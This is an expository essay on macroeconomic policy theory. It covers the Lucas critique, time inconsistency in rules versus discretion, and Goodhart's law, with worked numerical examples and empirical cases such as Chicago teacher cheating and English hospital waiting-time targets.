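If the slope is 0.5 and inflation varies around an average of 2 percent, which people expect, an economist who collects the data will find that the output gap equals 0.5 × inflation − 1. The relation is stable and fits well, and adding earlier years' inflation doesn't improve it. It seems to show that 4 percent inflation would keep output 1 percent above normal indefinitely. But once the government aims at 4 percent and people come to expect it, the gap returns to zero, because the constant in the fitted equation is −0.5 times expected inflation and has changed from −1 to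 −2.

If a government makes inflation more erratic to keep people guessing, output responds less to each surprise. Suppliers respond to a change in their own price only to the extent that such changes usually reflect conditions in their own market. The slope is therefore proportional to R/(R + G), where R is the variance of relative prices and G is the variance of surprises in the general price level. If R and G start equal and the government triples G, the ratio falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and a surprise of a given size raises output by half as much as before.

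According to Lucas and Sargent, models of the late 1960s implied that the United States could combine 4 percent inflation with 4 percent unemployment. In the 1970s the country instead had inflation above 10 percent and the highest unemployment since the 1930s, which they called "econometric failure on a grand scale". According to the historian Sergi, Keynesian economists replied that the parameters of their models had stayed stable, and that adding supply shocks explained the combination of inflation and stagnation more simply. A supply shock, such as a jump in the price of oil, raises inflation and unemployment together even if nobody's behaviour has changed. The 1970s are therefore weaker evidence for the critique than its popularity suggests. Stanley Fischer remarked in 1983 that it had triumphed "without any detailed empirical support" beyond Lucas's accusation that the models had predicted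 too little inflation.

Glasner (2013), in *The Lucas Critique Revisited*, objects to Lucas's example. Lucas assumed an economy with a single good, where the only thing that can go wrong is that suppliers misjudge the general price level. Glasner compares this to proving a theorem about all triangles by drawing an equilateral one. He has a point about the vertical long-run Phillips curve, which may not hold in a richer model. But one plausible case is enough for the argument about θ, which is that a good fit doesn't guarantee a usable trade-off.

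### What a wrong strength does to a feedback rule

An error by a factor of 4.5 would worry a control engineer more than an error in most other numbers. In the scalar example, y(t+1) = 0.8y(t) + 0.5u(t), the rule u = −1.6y cancels each gap exactly. Suppose the planner took the 0.5 from a period when people regarded each measure as permanent, and now switches the measure on and off to stabilise the economy. If the instrument turns out to be 4.5 times as strong, the 0.5 becomes 2.25, and the rule gives

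y(t+1) = (0.8 − 1.6 × 2.25) × y(t) = −2.8 × y(t)

A gap of 1 becomes −2.8, then 7.8, then −22, so the controller now produces the swings it was supposed to remove. The rule keeps the gap from growing only if the instrument is at most 2.25 times as strong as the planner thinks. Beyond that, every correction overshoots by more than the gap it corrects. The 4.5 comes from a different model, so this is an illustration and not an estimate for any economy.

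The engineer could reasonably respond by measuring the strength again, and the rule u = −0.36y would work if the strength stayed at its true value of 2.25. But the strength depends on how the planner uses the instrument. In the formula behind the tax credit example, a credit that lasts two years on average, instead of one, has 3.1 times the standard effect, and one that lasts four years has 2.3 times. If the new rule leaves the credit on for longer than the old one did, the measurement is out of date as soon as the planner acts on it.

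But a planner who knows from the formula how strength varies with duration can solve for the rule and the strength together, which is essentially the remedy Lucas proposed. He replaced the fixed θ with θ(λ), where λ (lambda) stands for the numbers in the government's rule, such as how long a credit lasts and how often it returns. The economist then compares policies by comparing values of λ, letting θ change with each.

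This works only if people know the rule. If a government changes course through a series of unexplained decisions, people will work out the new pattern slowly and in ways that no outsider can predict. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence". He thought good estimates were possible for a credit written into the tax code with clear conditions. For the credit of 1962, he thought they were perhaps impossible, because it was new and nobody knows what rule firms believed the government was following.

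He argued that nobody could establish from data that some person or committee with a free hand would do better than any rule, because data can only be used to compare one rule with another. Theory doesn't rule out that they would, and he didn't claim that rules always beat judgment.

### Are tastes and technology fixed?

To find θ(λ), an economist needs something that doesn't change when λ does. Lucas's followers chose preferences and technology, such as how patient households are, how readily they work more for better pay, and how much an extra machine adds to output. Economists call a model microfounded if it is built on these. The standard kind, which many central banks use, is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model.

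Lucas wrote in 1981 that "it seems reasonable to hope that neither tastes nor technology vary systematically" with policy. But the 15 percent depreciation rate in his own example could vary with policy, because it depends partly on when firms choose to repair or scrap their machines. A firm that expects a tax credit within a few years may patch up its old machines until the credit arrives, and then scrap them all at once.

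Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, make a similar point about technology in general. Firms direct their research towards saving whatever is expensive, so a policy that changes the relative price of labour and machines will in time change what machines can do. To see whether such drift matters in practice, they estimated a DSGE model on 184 quarters of American data and let some of its parameters move. The model assumes that a fixed share of firms can reset their prices each quarter, but when they let this share vary, it rose when inflation was high and fell when inflation was low. One would expect this if firms choose when to change their prices, and it means that the share isn't a fixed feature of the economy. They admitted that the sample was short and the estimates imprecise, and that changes in the size of the shocks could look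 like changes in the parameters.

Cogley (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, disputed the finding. The original paper had let only one parameter move at a time, so it held the central bank's rule fixed whenever it let the pricing parameters drift. If the bank's behaviour was what changed, the pricing parameters would have moved to make up for it. In work with Argia Sbordone, Cogley kept the pricing parameters constant and let the long-run trend of inflation drift instead. The model's inflation forecasts then had a correlation of 0.979 with those of a flexible statistical model. It also implied that half of all prices last no more than about 4.1 months, close to the 4.4 months that other researchers had found in records of individual prices. That agreement with separate evidence makes Cogley's reading more persuasive for the United States since 1960, though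 he said the question remained open.

He was less reassuring about the principle, pointing out that Lucas had said the old models were not structural but had never said the new ones were. A microfounded model is invariant to policy changes if it is correct. If it is only an approximation, estimation picks the parameter values that make it fit best, and different values will usually fit best after a change of policy, even if a parameter is named after a basic preference such as patience.

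A simulation shows how large the damage can be. In *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010) built an artificial economy in which households differ in wealth and productivity, each person either works full hours or doesn't work, and nobody's tastes ever change. They then fitted a model with one representative household, using only the national totals, as an economist who couldn't see individual households would.

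The simple model fitted 200 quarters of data so well that the odds favoured it over a flexible statistical model by about ten billion to one. But when Chang and colleagues changed taxes or transfers in the artificial economy and estimated again, several of the "deep" parameters moved. One was the responsiveness of labour supply to pay. It was 0.4 for each household in the artificial economy, but the economist's estimate was between 1.6 and 1.9, because it mainly reflected how many people were on the verge of taking or leaving a job, a number that changes with policy. Average productivity also shifted, because the workers who leave when transfers rise are mostly the less productive ones.

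They then used the simple model to predict the effects of raising the share of tax revenue paid out as transfers from 36 to 50 percent:

| | Predicted by the simple model (90% range) | Actual change in the artificial economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | −3.2 to −3.0 percent | −5.3 percent |
| Output | −3.2 to −3.0 percent | −2.2 percent |
| Consumption | +1.8 to +2.0 percent | +3.1 percent |

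All three outcomes lie far outside the ranges. Worse, when Chang and colleagues used the model to rank five policies by their effect on welfare, a cut in labour tax came first, but the increase in transfers was best. An economist in that world would have met every formal requirement of Lucas's followers and still have given the wrong advice with great confidence.

### Objections from outside the programme

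Glasner (2015), in *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique*, argues that the problem goes deeper than approximation. Economists estimate the parameters of these models by assuming that the economy is in equilibrium, with everyone's plans fitting together. If the economy was closer to equilibrium in the years that supplied the data than in the forecast years, the estimates will mislead, as those of the older models did. Robert Solow had already objected in 1978 that assuming everyone optimises implies very little in itself, and that "anything useful has to come from knowing what they optimize", and under what constraints. Romer, who quotes Solow's speech at length in *Solow's Choice*, thinks Lucas and Sargent were right that the big models of the day were fatally flawed, but wrong to claim that their own models already showed active monetary policy to be useless. He reports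 that Lucas has since conceded the second point.

Marcellino and Salmon use control theory to challenge the critique. They start from an argument by the economist Christopher Sims that rational people know policies change and will have allowed for this in their plans. If so, a change of policy is the kind of event they were prepared for, and they have no reason to behave differently. In the tax credit example, firms that already see a one-in-five chance of a credit have built it into their behaviour, so data from those years will contain the right response to it. The planner can rely on those data as long as the odds stay the same, but the critique applies if the planner changes them.

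Marcellino and Salmon go further and suggest that people follow *robust* rules, the kind engineers design to perform acceptably under every condition in a stated range instead of perfectly under one. A firm with such a rule doesn't need to change it when policy moves within the range, so a model fitted to its past behaviour stays valid. They concede that the critique applies again once policy leaves the range. The idea is plausible where little money is at stake or where people can't easily tell one policy from another. It is harder to believe of a firm that would pay 17.6 a year to use a machine under a temporary credit and 26.1 under a permanent one, since reacting to both in the same way would waste money.

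That leaves open how much θ moves in a given case. Lucas and Sargent themselves wrote in 1978 that whether a model is structural is "an empirical, not a theoretical" question. Sergi traces two traditions to the critique. One took it as a demand for microfoundations, and the other as a demand that modellers check whether their parameters stay stable. The simple model in the simulation by Chang and colleagues had microfoundations and still failed, which supports the second tradition.

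Cogley and Yagihashi (2011) offer the best defence of microfounded models in *Are DSGE Approximating Models Invariant to Shifts in Policy?* They accept these criticisms and agree that strict invariance is unattainable, but ask whether approximate invariance is good enough. In their example, the central bank uses a model with the wrong Phillips curve. Firms in the simulated economy decide when to change their prices, while the bank's model assumes that the timing is random. Some of the bank's parameter estimates shift when policy shifts, but the policies it derives from the model still work well.

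Their result is compatible with that of Chang and colleagues. Even in the artificial economy where the simple model predicted the effects of transfers so badly, a rise in the tax on capital left employment almost unchanged. The model's parameters hardly moved, and it predicted this change better than the other two changes to a single tax or transfer. Transfers changed who went to work, which the model could not represent. An economist with only the national totals would have seen an excellent fit before either policy change.

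## Time inconsistency: why the best decision at each moment can give a worse result

Suppose a planner has solved Lucas's problem, with a model that correctly predicts how people will respond to any rule. Kydland and Prescott argued that this planner can still do badly, because people act today on what they expect it to do tomorrow. By tomorrow they have already acted, so the planner no longer has a reason to consider how its choice influenced them. People who understand this will have taken it into account when they acted.

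Economists call a plan *time inconsistent* when it is best at the start but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. A planner with *commitment* can bind its later decisions so that participants can rely on them, while a planner with *discretion* chooses whatever action is best at each moment.

Kydland and Prescott used two periods to show the difference. Let p1 and p2 be the planner's policies, x1 and x2 the participants' decisions, and S the score that everyone wants to be high. Participants choose x1 with an eye to both policies, and x2 depends on x1 and both policies. A planner who waits until the second period to choose p2 will set it so that

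∂S/∂p2 + ∂S/∂x2 × ∂x2/∂p2 = 0

Here ∂S/∂p2 is the change in S for a small change in p2 when nothing else moves. The planner counts the direct effect of the policy and its effect through what participants do in the second period. A planner who fixes p2 at the start, and is sure to stick to it, sets it so that

∂S/∂p2 + ∂S/∂x2 × ∂x2/∂p2 + ∂x1/∂p2 × (∂S/∂x1 + ∂S/∂x2 × ∂x2/∂x1) = 0

The extra term is the effect of p2 on what people do in the first period, x1, multiplied by the effect of x1 on the score. The planner who waits leaves it out because x1 has already happened. The two planners choose the same policy only if x1 doesn't depend on p2 or if changing x1 wouldn't affect the score. Both planners count every effect their decision can still have, so neither is short-sighted.

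### Flood plains, patents and savings

Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the site is worth 30 more to builders than a site on higher ground, that floods would do damage of 80, and that levees to prevent them would cost the government 50. Society loses 20 if people build and the government protects them, and 50 if it doesn't, so nobody should build there. Nobody would if the government could bind itself never to build levees, because they would be risking 80 to gain 30. But once the houses are there, the government's best decision is to spend 50 to prevent damage of 80. People who foresee this build on the plain, gain 30 and leave taxpayers to pay the 50. A law against building there would prevent this.

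Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented a drug, the efficient policy is to let every manufacturer copy it, but if governments did this each time, few firms would pay for research. Kydland and Prescott remark that hardly anyone would take that policy seriously. Economists instead compare rules by asking how long a patent should last, and Kydland and Prescott wanted them to treat inflation and taxes the same way. They suspected that oil companies were already holding back investment in 1977 because they expected price controls. A tax on the companies' "excessive" profits could also affect their future decisions, even though its supporters were right that it could not affect past ones.

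*Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004) explains the two economists' Nobel-winning work with an example about savings. A government that wants only its citizens' welfare can tax income from savings or from work. Before people save, its best choice is a moderate tax on income from savings, so that they aren't discouraged from saving. Once they have saved, that tax can no longer discourage them, but a tax on wages still discourages work. The government's best choice is then to take all the income from savings before taxing wages. People foresee this and save nothing, so the whole tax burden falls on wages, and everyone is worse off than if the government could have committed to the moderate tax.

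Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, gives two conditions for a conflict between a benevolent government and the people it serves. People's present choices must depend on the policy they expect, and those choices must affect others in ways that the people making them ignore. A household that saves more enlarges the tax base for everyone, but it has no reason to consider the benefit to others. Households in these models have identical tastes, yet each would like the *others* to save more than they do. Stokey therefore calls the appearance of a shared objective somewhat illusory.

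### Two percent inflation and nothing to show for it

Kydland and Prescott's best-known example concerns inflation. In a version with numbers, unemployment and the planner's loss are

unemployment = u* + 0.5 × (expected inflation − inflation)

loss = 0.5 × inflation² + 4 × unemployment

Suppose the normal rate of unemployment, u*, is 5 percent. An extra point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point, which reduces the loss by 2. But inflation also adds to the loss, at a rate that grows with inflation and reaches 2 per point when inflation is 2 percent. A planner who takes expectations as given therefore chooses 2 percent inflation.

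| | Planner sets 0% | Planner sets 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Participants expect 0% | unemployment 5%, loss 20 | unemployment 4%, loss 18 |
| Participants expect 2% | unemployment 6%, loss 24 | unemployment 5%, loss 22 |

Whatever participants expect, the planner does better by setting inflation at 2 percent. Participants can work this out, so they expect 2 percent, and the loss is 22. Everyone would prefer zero inflation with a loss of 20, since unemployment is 5 percent either way. But the planner can't achieve this by announcing zero, because anyone who knows the table will expect the planner to set 2 percent anyway.

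A planner who cares more about unemployment gets a worse result. If the planner gives unemployment a weight of 8 instead of 4, inflation rises to 4 percent and unemployment stays where it was. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff concluded from this that the decision should go to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker gives unemployment a weight of 1, inflation falls to 0.5 percent, and the public's loss, calculated with the public's own weights, is 20.125. The Academy credits research of this kind with influencing central bank reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and Britain.

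The Academy also thinks the argument explains why many countries had high inflation in the 1970s despite repeated promises to end it. Chatelain and Ralf disagree. They point out that the example assumes a planner who wants unemployment to be lower than the economy can sustain. Robert Barro and David Gordon, who made the example famous in 1983, defended this assumption in a single sentence, saying that taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment too low. If the planner instead wants to keep unemployment at its normal rate, the temptation disappears and inflation is zero. Chatelain and Ralf also quote the economist Alan Blinder, who blames the inflation of the 1970s on more obvious causes, such as the Vietnam War and two jumps in the price of oil. He adds that Paul Volcker at the Federal Reserve and Margaret Thatcher in Britain brought it down painfully without giving in to the temptation.

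These are good objections to the theory as a history of the 1970s. They don't affect the examples of the flood plain and the savings tax, where the government wants exactly what its citizens want.

### The best plan can be computed

The inflation example casts doubt on Kydland and Prescott's verdict against control theory. A planner who can commit knows that people will expect whatever it commits to, so it replaces expected inflation with inflation in the first equation. Unemployment is then 5 percent whatever the planner does, and the loss becomes 0.5 × inflation² + 20, which is lowest at zero inflation. A planner with discretion minimises the loss first, and expectations catch up afterwards. Both planners use the same mathematics, but only the one who can commit can act on the better answer.

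Control engineers had already found the problem. Chatelain and Ralf trace it to a 1973 paper by Marwan Simaan and Jose Cruz, two electrical engineers whose research the US Air Force partly funded. They studied games in which a leader announces a plan and followers respond to it, and showed that the leader's best plan at the start is no longer the best when reconsidered at any later date. Bellman's dynamic programming assumes that the rest of a best plan stays best as it is carried out, which is not true in these games. Kydland cited the two engineers in 1975 and presented the idea at a conference that year, where an engineer in the audience remarked, "you just have to treat it like a game theory problem".

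In 1978 the economist Guillermo Calvo suggested requiring the government to choose its best plan once and then stick to it. Under that constraint, economists can compute the plan by extending the ordinary methods of optimal control. Lars Ljungqvist and Thomas Sargent write in a leading textbook that later work has overturned Prescott's pessimism, and they give part of the credit to a 1980 paper by Kydland and Prescott.

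Kydland and Prescott softened their position in *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations* (1980). They stressed that a rule can respond systematically to economic conditions and need not hold taxes or money growth constant. They also reported that Bellman's principle holds if the planner must choose policies that match what people expected when they made their earlier decisions. They still advised against seeking the best policy, because it might be too complicated to explain to the public, it needed estimates that nobody had, and it would almost surely be time inconsistent. With uncertainty included, it was also beyond the computing methods of the time. They recommended nearly constant tax rates, because these raise money at the lowest cost to the economy.

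### Did the argument hold back useful methods?

Chatelain and Ralf argue more broadly that Lucas, Kydland and Prescott stretched valid results into false general claims because they had taken sides against active policy. They say this kept newer control methods, including robust control from engineering, out of leading macroeconomic research for nearly twenty years. John Taylor called the period a "dark age" for practical research on monetary policy. Central banks kept using feedback, but Chatelain and Ralf say the banks' advisers found it harder to publish in the top journals.

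The success of the Taylor rule ended this period, partly by changing what economists meant by a "rule". When Milton Friedman opened the debate in 1948, a "rule" meant a policy that didn't react to the state of the economy, and "discretion" meant feedback. Taylor called his feedback formula a rule, so economists who had argued against discretion could accept feedback and still say they favored rules.

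The case for a delay is persuasive, though it rests largely on the recollections of Taylor and others who wanted more research of this kind. The claim about motives is harder to establish, and the 1977 paper only partly supports it. In Kydland and Prescott's tax-credit simulations, whenever repeated re-optimisation settled on a policy, they found a simple feedback rule that did better, usually by a wide margin. Yet they recommended constant tax rates and constant growth of the money supply until economists had a tested theory of the business cycle. Time inconsistency doesn't imply that advice, which rests on ignorance about how the economy works.

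Chatelain and Ralf also argue that the planner often gains little by departing from the original plan. The path hardly changes if the initial shock was small, if the planner reconsiders soon afterwards, or if the planner has very strong reason, or almost none, to avoid moving the policy instrument. Their argument covers only what the planner gains by surprising people who trusted it, and leaves out what everyone loses when people expect it to reconsider every time. In the savings example, that expectation stops saving altogether. Still, the problem is easier to solve when the planner gains little by departing, because a small penalty is then enough to hold it to its plan.

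### Reputation as a substitute for commitment

The loss of a good reputation can be such a penalty. In the inflation example, suppose participants expect zero inflation until the planner first breaks its word, and 2 percent ever after. Breaking it lowers the loss by 2 in that year, from 20 to 18, and raises it by 2 in every later year, from 20 to 22. If the planner gives each year a weight of d times the year before, the later costs add up to

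2 × (d + d² + d³ + …) = 2 × d/(1 − d)

This penalty is more than 2 whenever d is above one half, so a planner who gives next year more than half the weight of this year keeps its promise even if no law enforces it. A minister who expects to leave office within the year might break it. Participants also need a long memory, because if they forgave the planner after one year, the penalty would be only 2 × d and the planner would always gain by breaking its promise.

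People must also be able to see what the planner did. Stokey compares a central bank that fixes its exchange rate, which everyone can check, with one that promises a certain growth of the money supply, which people in her model can only infer from inflation. Under the money rule, bad luck sometimes looks like cheating, and the bank loses its reputation even though it kept its word. She finds that a bank that cannot commit to future policy may do better by fixing the exchange rate, even if this controls inflation less tightly. But models of this kind have many possible outcomes, and Stokey asks why anyone should expect the best one.

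### When a planner regains control

In *The theory of economic policy*, the economists Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011) try to work out in general when people's foresight defeats a planner. They start from Jan Tinbergen's "golden rule" of the 1950s, that a planner can reach its targets if it has as many independent instruments as targets. They apply it to games between governments, central banks, unions and other players. A player who satisfies the rule gets the values it wants for its targets, and the others can't change them. If two players satisfy it but want different values for the same target, the game has no equilibrium.

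The planner in the inflation example fails this test. It has one instrument, inflation, but two targets, low inflation and low unemployment, and participants' expectations cancel inflation's effect on unemployment.

*A general theory of controllability and expectations anchoring for small-open economies* (Hughes Hallett, Di Bartolomeo and Acocella, 2011) adds that people's foresight can help the planner, because an announcement they believe works as an extra instrument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each point on this year's interest rate lowers this year's inflation by 0.1 and output by 0.4, and that each point people expect for next year lowers this year's inflation by 0.6 and output by 0.4. A planner who cuts the rate by one point now and announces a one-point rise for next year lowers inflation by 0.5 and leaves output unchanged. Changing the current rate alone would also have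 changed output. In general, to reach n targets a planner needs n current or announced moves, and no move may have effects that a combination of the others could reproduce. The model must also determine what people will expect under each plan.

Hughes Hallett and colleagues conclude that time inconsistency is the exception, since a planner who can reach all its targets has no reason to depart from its plan. That is right if the planner has enough instruments in every period, but less convincing if announcements have to make up for missing ones. In the example, this year's inflation has already fallen by the time the promised rise is due, and the rise would then reduce next year's output. The planner would rather skip the rise unless it can offset the loss another way, and people with rational expectations will wonder whether it will go ahead. Hughes Hallett and colleagues allow that the planner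 may never carry out its announcements and say this does no harm as long as people genuinely expect it to, but time inconsistency gives people a reason not to expect it.

They also accept that a planner needs commitment when their conditions fail, which may happen often. In one of their examples, a central bank with one interest rate and four targets can reach them all this year only by also announcing its rates for the next three years. They admit that people may not believe such an announcement. Acocella and colleagues add that if using an instrument adds to the planner's losses, it counts as another target, so the planner never has enough instruments. The loss function that the Fed's staff use with FRB/US penalises changes in the interest rate, so by this test the Fed has too few instruments to reach all its targets.

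Kydland and Prescott's sweeping claim about control theory was therefore wrong, but a narrower one holds. If people's choices now depend on what the planner will do later, and the planner can't reach all its targets, then choosing the best action at each date generally gives a worse result than a binding plan. The size of the loss varies. It is 2 out of 22 in the inflation example, but a government that is free to seize savings can end up with no savings to tax.

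### Rules that are hard to rewrite

As safeguards, Kydland and Prescott proposed that the rules be simple, so that everyone notices when the planner departs from them, and slow to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress could pass rules for taxes and the money supply that take effect only after two years. By then, most of the people a sudden change would have caught off guard will have had time to adjust.

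They were writing about legislatures, but the reasoning also applies to a program that sets prices or pays benefits. Even if the program always follows its current rule, participants will expect the rule to change if the program's owner can gain by rewriting it. To rely on the current rule, they would need to know who can change it and how much notice they will get, and be able to check which version is running. The Academy points out that a simple rule can't respond to events nobody foresaw, and may do more harm than discretion if those events are large.

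In Stokey's numerical example of a savings tax, the government needs money in half of all years, and nobody invests if it has no way to commit. A simple fixed cap on the tax achieves about 99 percent of the improvement that an ideal plan would bring, by a calculation from her figures. She then supposes that a short-sighted government, which seizes investments whenever it needs money, may be in office in any year. A good government with discretion must then offer investors better terms to make up for that risk. Once the chance of a short-sighted government exceeds about 40 percent, people are better off under the cap, even though it also restricts the good government.

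## Goodhart's law: what happens when a measure becomes a target

Lucas, like Kydland and Prescott, assumes that the planner can measure the outcome it cares about, but many planners can't. A school authority wants children to learn but has only their test scores, and a health ministry wants healthy citizens but measures how long they wait for an operation. A *proxy measure* is a quantity that a planner measures in place of the outcome it wants. *Gaming* means improving a proxy measure without improving the outcome it stands for. Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure becomes less reliable once a planner uses it as a target.

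### A joke about monetary policy

In the early 1970s economists at the Bank of England, including Charles Goodhart, were estimating equations for the demand for money, which relate the amount of money that people and firms hold to income, interest rates and other factors. If such an equation is stable, a central bank can use it to work out which interest rate will keep the money stock on target. One of the Bank's papers concluded that the equations were accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* re-examined that finding in 1974 because of what had happened since.

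Goodhart later described the episode in an account that a blog reproduced as *goodharts law* (2018). He thought the oil shock, a property boom and bust, and sharp swings in interest rates would have weakened the equations anyway, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he stated this as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. He meant it as a throwaway joke. He wrote that the best place to find it now is the 1984 reprint of his paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*.

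Comparing the measures chosen as targets with the others gives better evidence than only comparing the chosen ones before and after, since the oil shock affected both groups. But central banks presumably chose the measures that had behaved most regularly in the past, and part of that regularity would have been luck. The regularity of the chosen measures was therefore likely to weaken most even if nobody responded to the targets.

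At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programmes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his law that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it tends "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the Soviet nail factory, which made its largest nails when the plan set a target weight and its smallest when the plan set a target number. In another, American police forces wanted to raise the share of crimes they solved, so burglars got lighter sentences for confessing to more burglaries, probably including some they hadn't committed. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits Campbell with noticing the problem before Goodhart.

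The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discussed the auditing of British universities. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* quotes her version as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The Lucas critique is about the relation between variables, while Strathern's law is about the measure itself. When Lucas's Phillips curve shifts, the inflation figure is still accurate, and only its relation to output has changed. When a teacher drills pupils on the exact questions in a test, the score stops showing what it used to. Goodhart's own remark is closer to Lucas, since he was talking about a relation between variables, while Campbell, like Strathern, was talking about the measure.

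Feedback control can cope, within limits, with a change in the equation that describes the system, but it fails when participants corrupt the measurement. If an office worker who feels cold puts a bag of ice on the thermostat, the controller will heat the building all day because the temperature reading stays too low.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four variants, only one of which needs a strategic participant.

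| Variant | What goes wrong | Example | Needs a strategic participant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing good luck | The best exam result overstates the candidate's ability | No, only statistical |
| Extremal | The measure leaves the range in which it worked | Wind gauges read too low in winds above their design limit | No, only statistical |
| Causal | The planner's own action breaks the link | So many windmills stand on a windy site that they slow the wind | No, but the planner must intervene |
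| Adversarial | Other people pursue their own goals through the measure | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones | Yes |

The regressional variant is the mildest and the hardest to avoid. Suppose an exam score is the sum of ability and luck, which vary equally. Candidates who score 20 points above average are then, on average, only 10 points above average in ability. The examiner should still pick the highest scorer, but should expect that candidate's ability to be closer to average than the score is. The central banks that chose the measure that looked most regular may have met the same effect.

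In the adversarial variant, participants can deliberately cause any of the other three. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases. In the first, which is closest to Campbell's law, participants exploit a measure that the planner only uses to choose between them. In the second, the *cobra effect*, the planner pays participants according to the measure. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and ended up with more cobras.

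*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use. The first point seems historically right. The classification is still useful because the variants need different remedies. A planner can allow for luck with simple statistics and avoid extremes by staying within the range of past data, but neither remedy will do much about a participant who is looking for a way to exploit the rule.

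### Paying for a score that people can game

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of the adversarial case in 1991. In a simple version with numbers, a teacher can put in real effort, a, or gaming, g. Each costs the teacher half its square, so a little is easy and a lot is hard. The planner wants a but sees only

score = a + 2g

Gaming therefore raises the score twice as fast as real effort does. If the planner pays a bonus of b for each point, the teacher chooses a and g to maximise

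b × (a + 2g) − a²/2 − g²/2

The answer is a = b and g = 2b, so the score is b + 4b = 5b. Gaming accounts for four-fifths of the score at any bonus rate.

To find the best rate, suppose each unit of real effort is worth 1. The bonus only moves money from the planner to the teacher, and the planner can recover it through a lower basic salary. But the planner must pay enough overall to make up for the teacher's trouble, including the trouble of gaming. The net value of the scheme is

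a − a²/2 − g²/2 = b − 2.5b²

The net value is highest when b = 0.2. If gaming were impossible, the net value would be b − b²/2 and the best rate would be b = 1.

| Bonus rate | Real effort | Gaming | Score | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | −1.5 |

When a planner raises the rate from 0.2 to 1, the scheme goes from slightly useful to worse than paying no bonus. But the score rises fivefold, so the planner may well conclude that the scheme is a great success.

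In the example so far, gaming only wastes the teacher's time. If each unit of gaming also does half a unit of harm to somebody else, the net value becomes −2.5b², so the best bonus is zero. In Holmström and Milgrom's theory, the harm usually comes from neglect, because people with several tasks shift their effort to the one that pays. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) cites this theory for the conclusion that public agencies with many objectives may need very weak incentives.

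The 2 in the score is an invented number, though, and the best bonus rate depends on it. If gaming raised the score only half as fast as real effort, the best rate would be 0.8. Knowing how easily people can game a real measure requires evidence.

### Teachers who changed the answers

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for an especially blunt form of gaming, in which teachers or administrators falsify test results. Their data included every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 of Chicago's public schools gave on a standardized test between 1993 and 2000.

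They looked for two signs. One was a class whose scores jumped in one year and then stalled or fell in the next, since pupils would keep what they had learned, but gains from altered answer sheets would disappear. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers from many pupils or a class that got the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong. Either sign can occur without cheating. But if 5 percent of classes showed each sign and the two were unrelated, only 0.25 percent would show both. The signs were almost unrelated in classes that were unlikely to have cheated, so finding far more classes with both than chance would predict points to cheating.

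Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms a year. The school system let them check their method by retesting some classes under conditions that prevented cheating. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes, while the others kept their gains.

Cheating was also more common where the incentives to cheat were stronger. The tests became more important in 1996, particularly for low-achieving pupils, and cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in the others. It was less common in classes with many pupils whose scores didn't count. This is good evidence that the cheating was strategic, because a general decline in honesty would have increased it in every classroom.

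Cheating had a much smaller effect on the city's results than in the model. According to The Chicago Reporter, an earlier version of the study found that cheating accounted for no more than 10 percent of the rise in test scores between 1993 and 1999. That version put cheating at only about 2 percent of classrooms. The later estimate might double cheating's share of the rise, but that would still be far below four-fifths. These figures cover only falsified answers. Jacob and Levitt cite other research showing that schools under pressure shifted teaching away from untested subjects and placed more pupils in special education, which may explain some of the remaining gain.

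### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2000 the government announced limits on how long patients in England could wait for a planned operation. The limit was 18 months in March 2001 and fell in steps to 6 months by the end of 2005. Under this system, which critics called "targets and terror", each hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) received a published rating of zero to three stars. Twelve trusts got no stars in 2001, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

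Bevan and Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) collected evidence of gaming under this and related targets. Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found signs that a third of the services had "corrected" their times. A graph of response times from one of these services has a spike at eight minutes. The four-hour limit for emergency departments started when a patient came through the door, so some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. Others met a target for finding patients a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

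The worst case was at a hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

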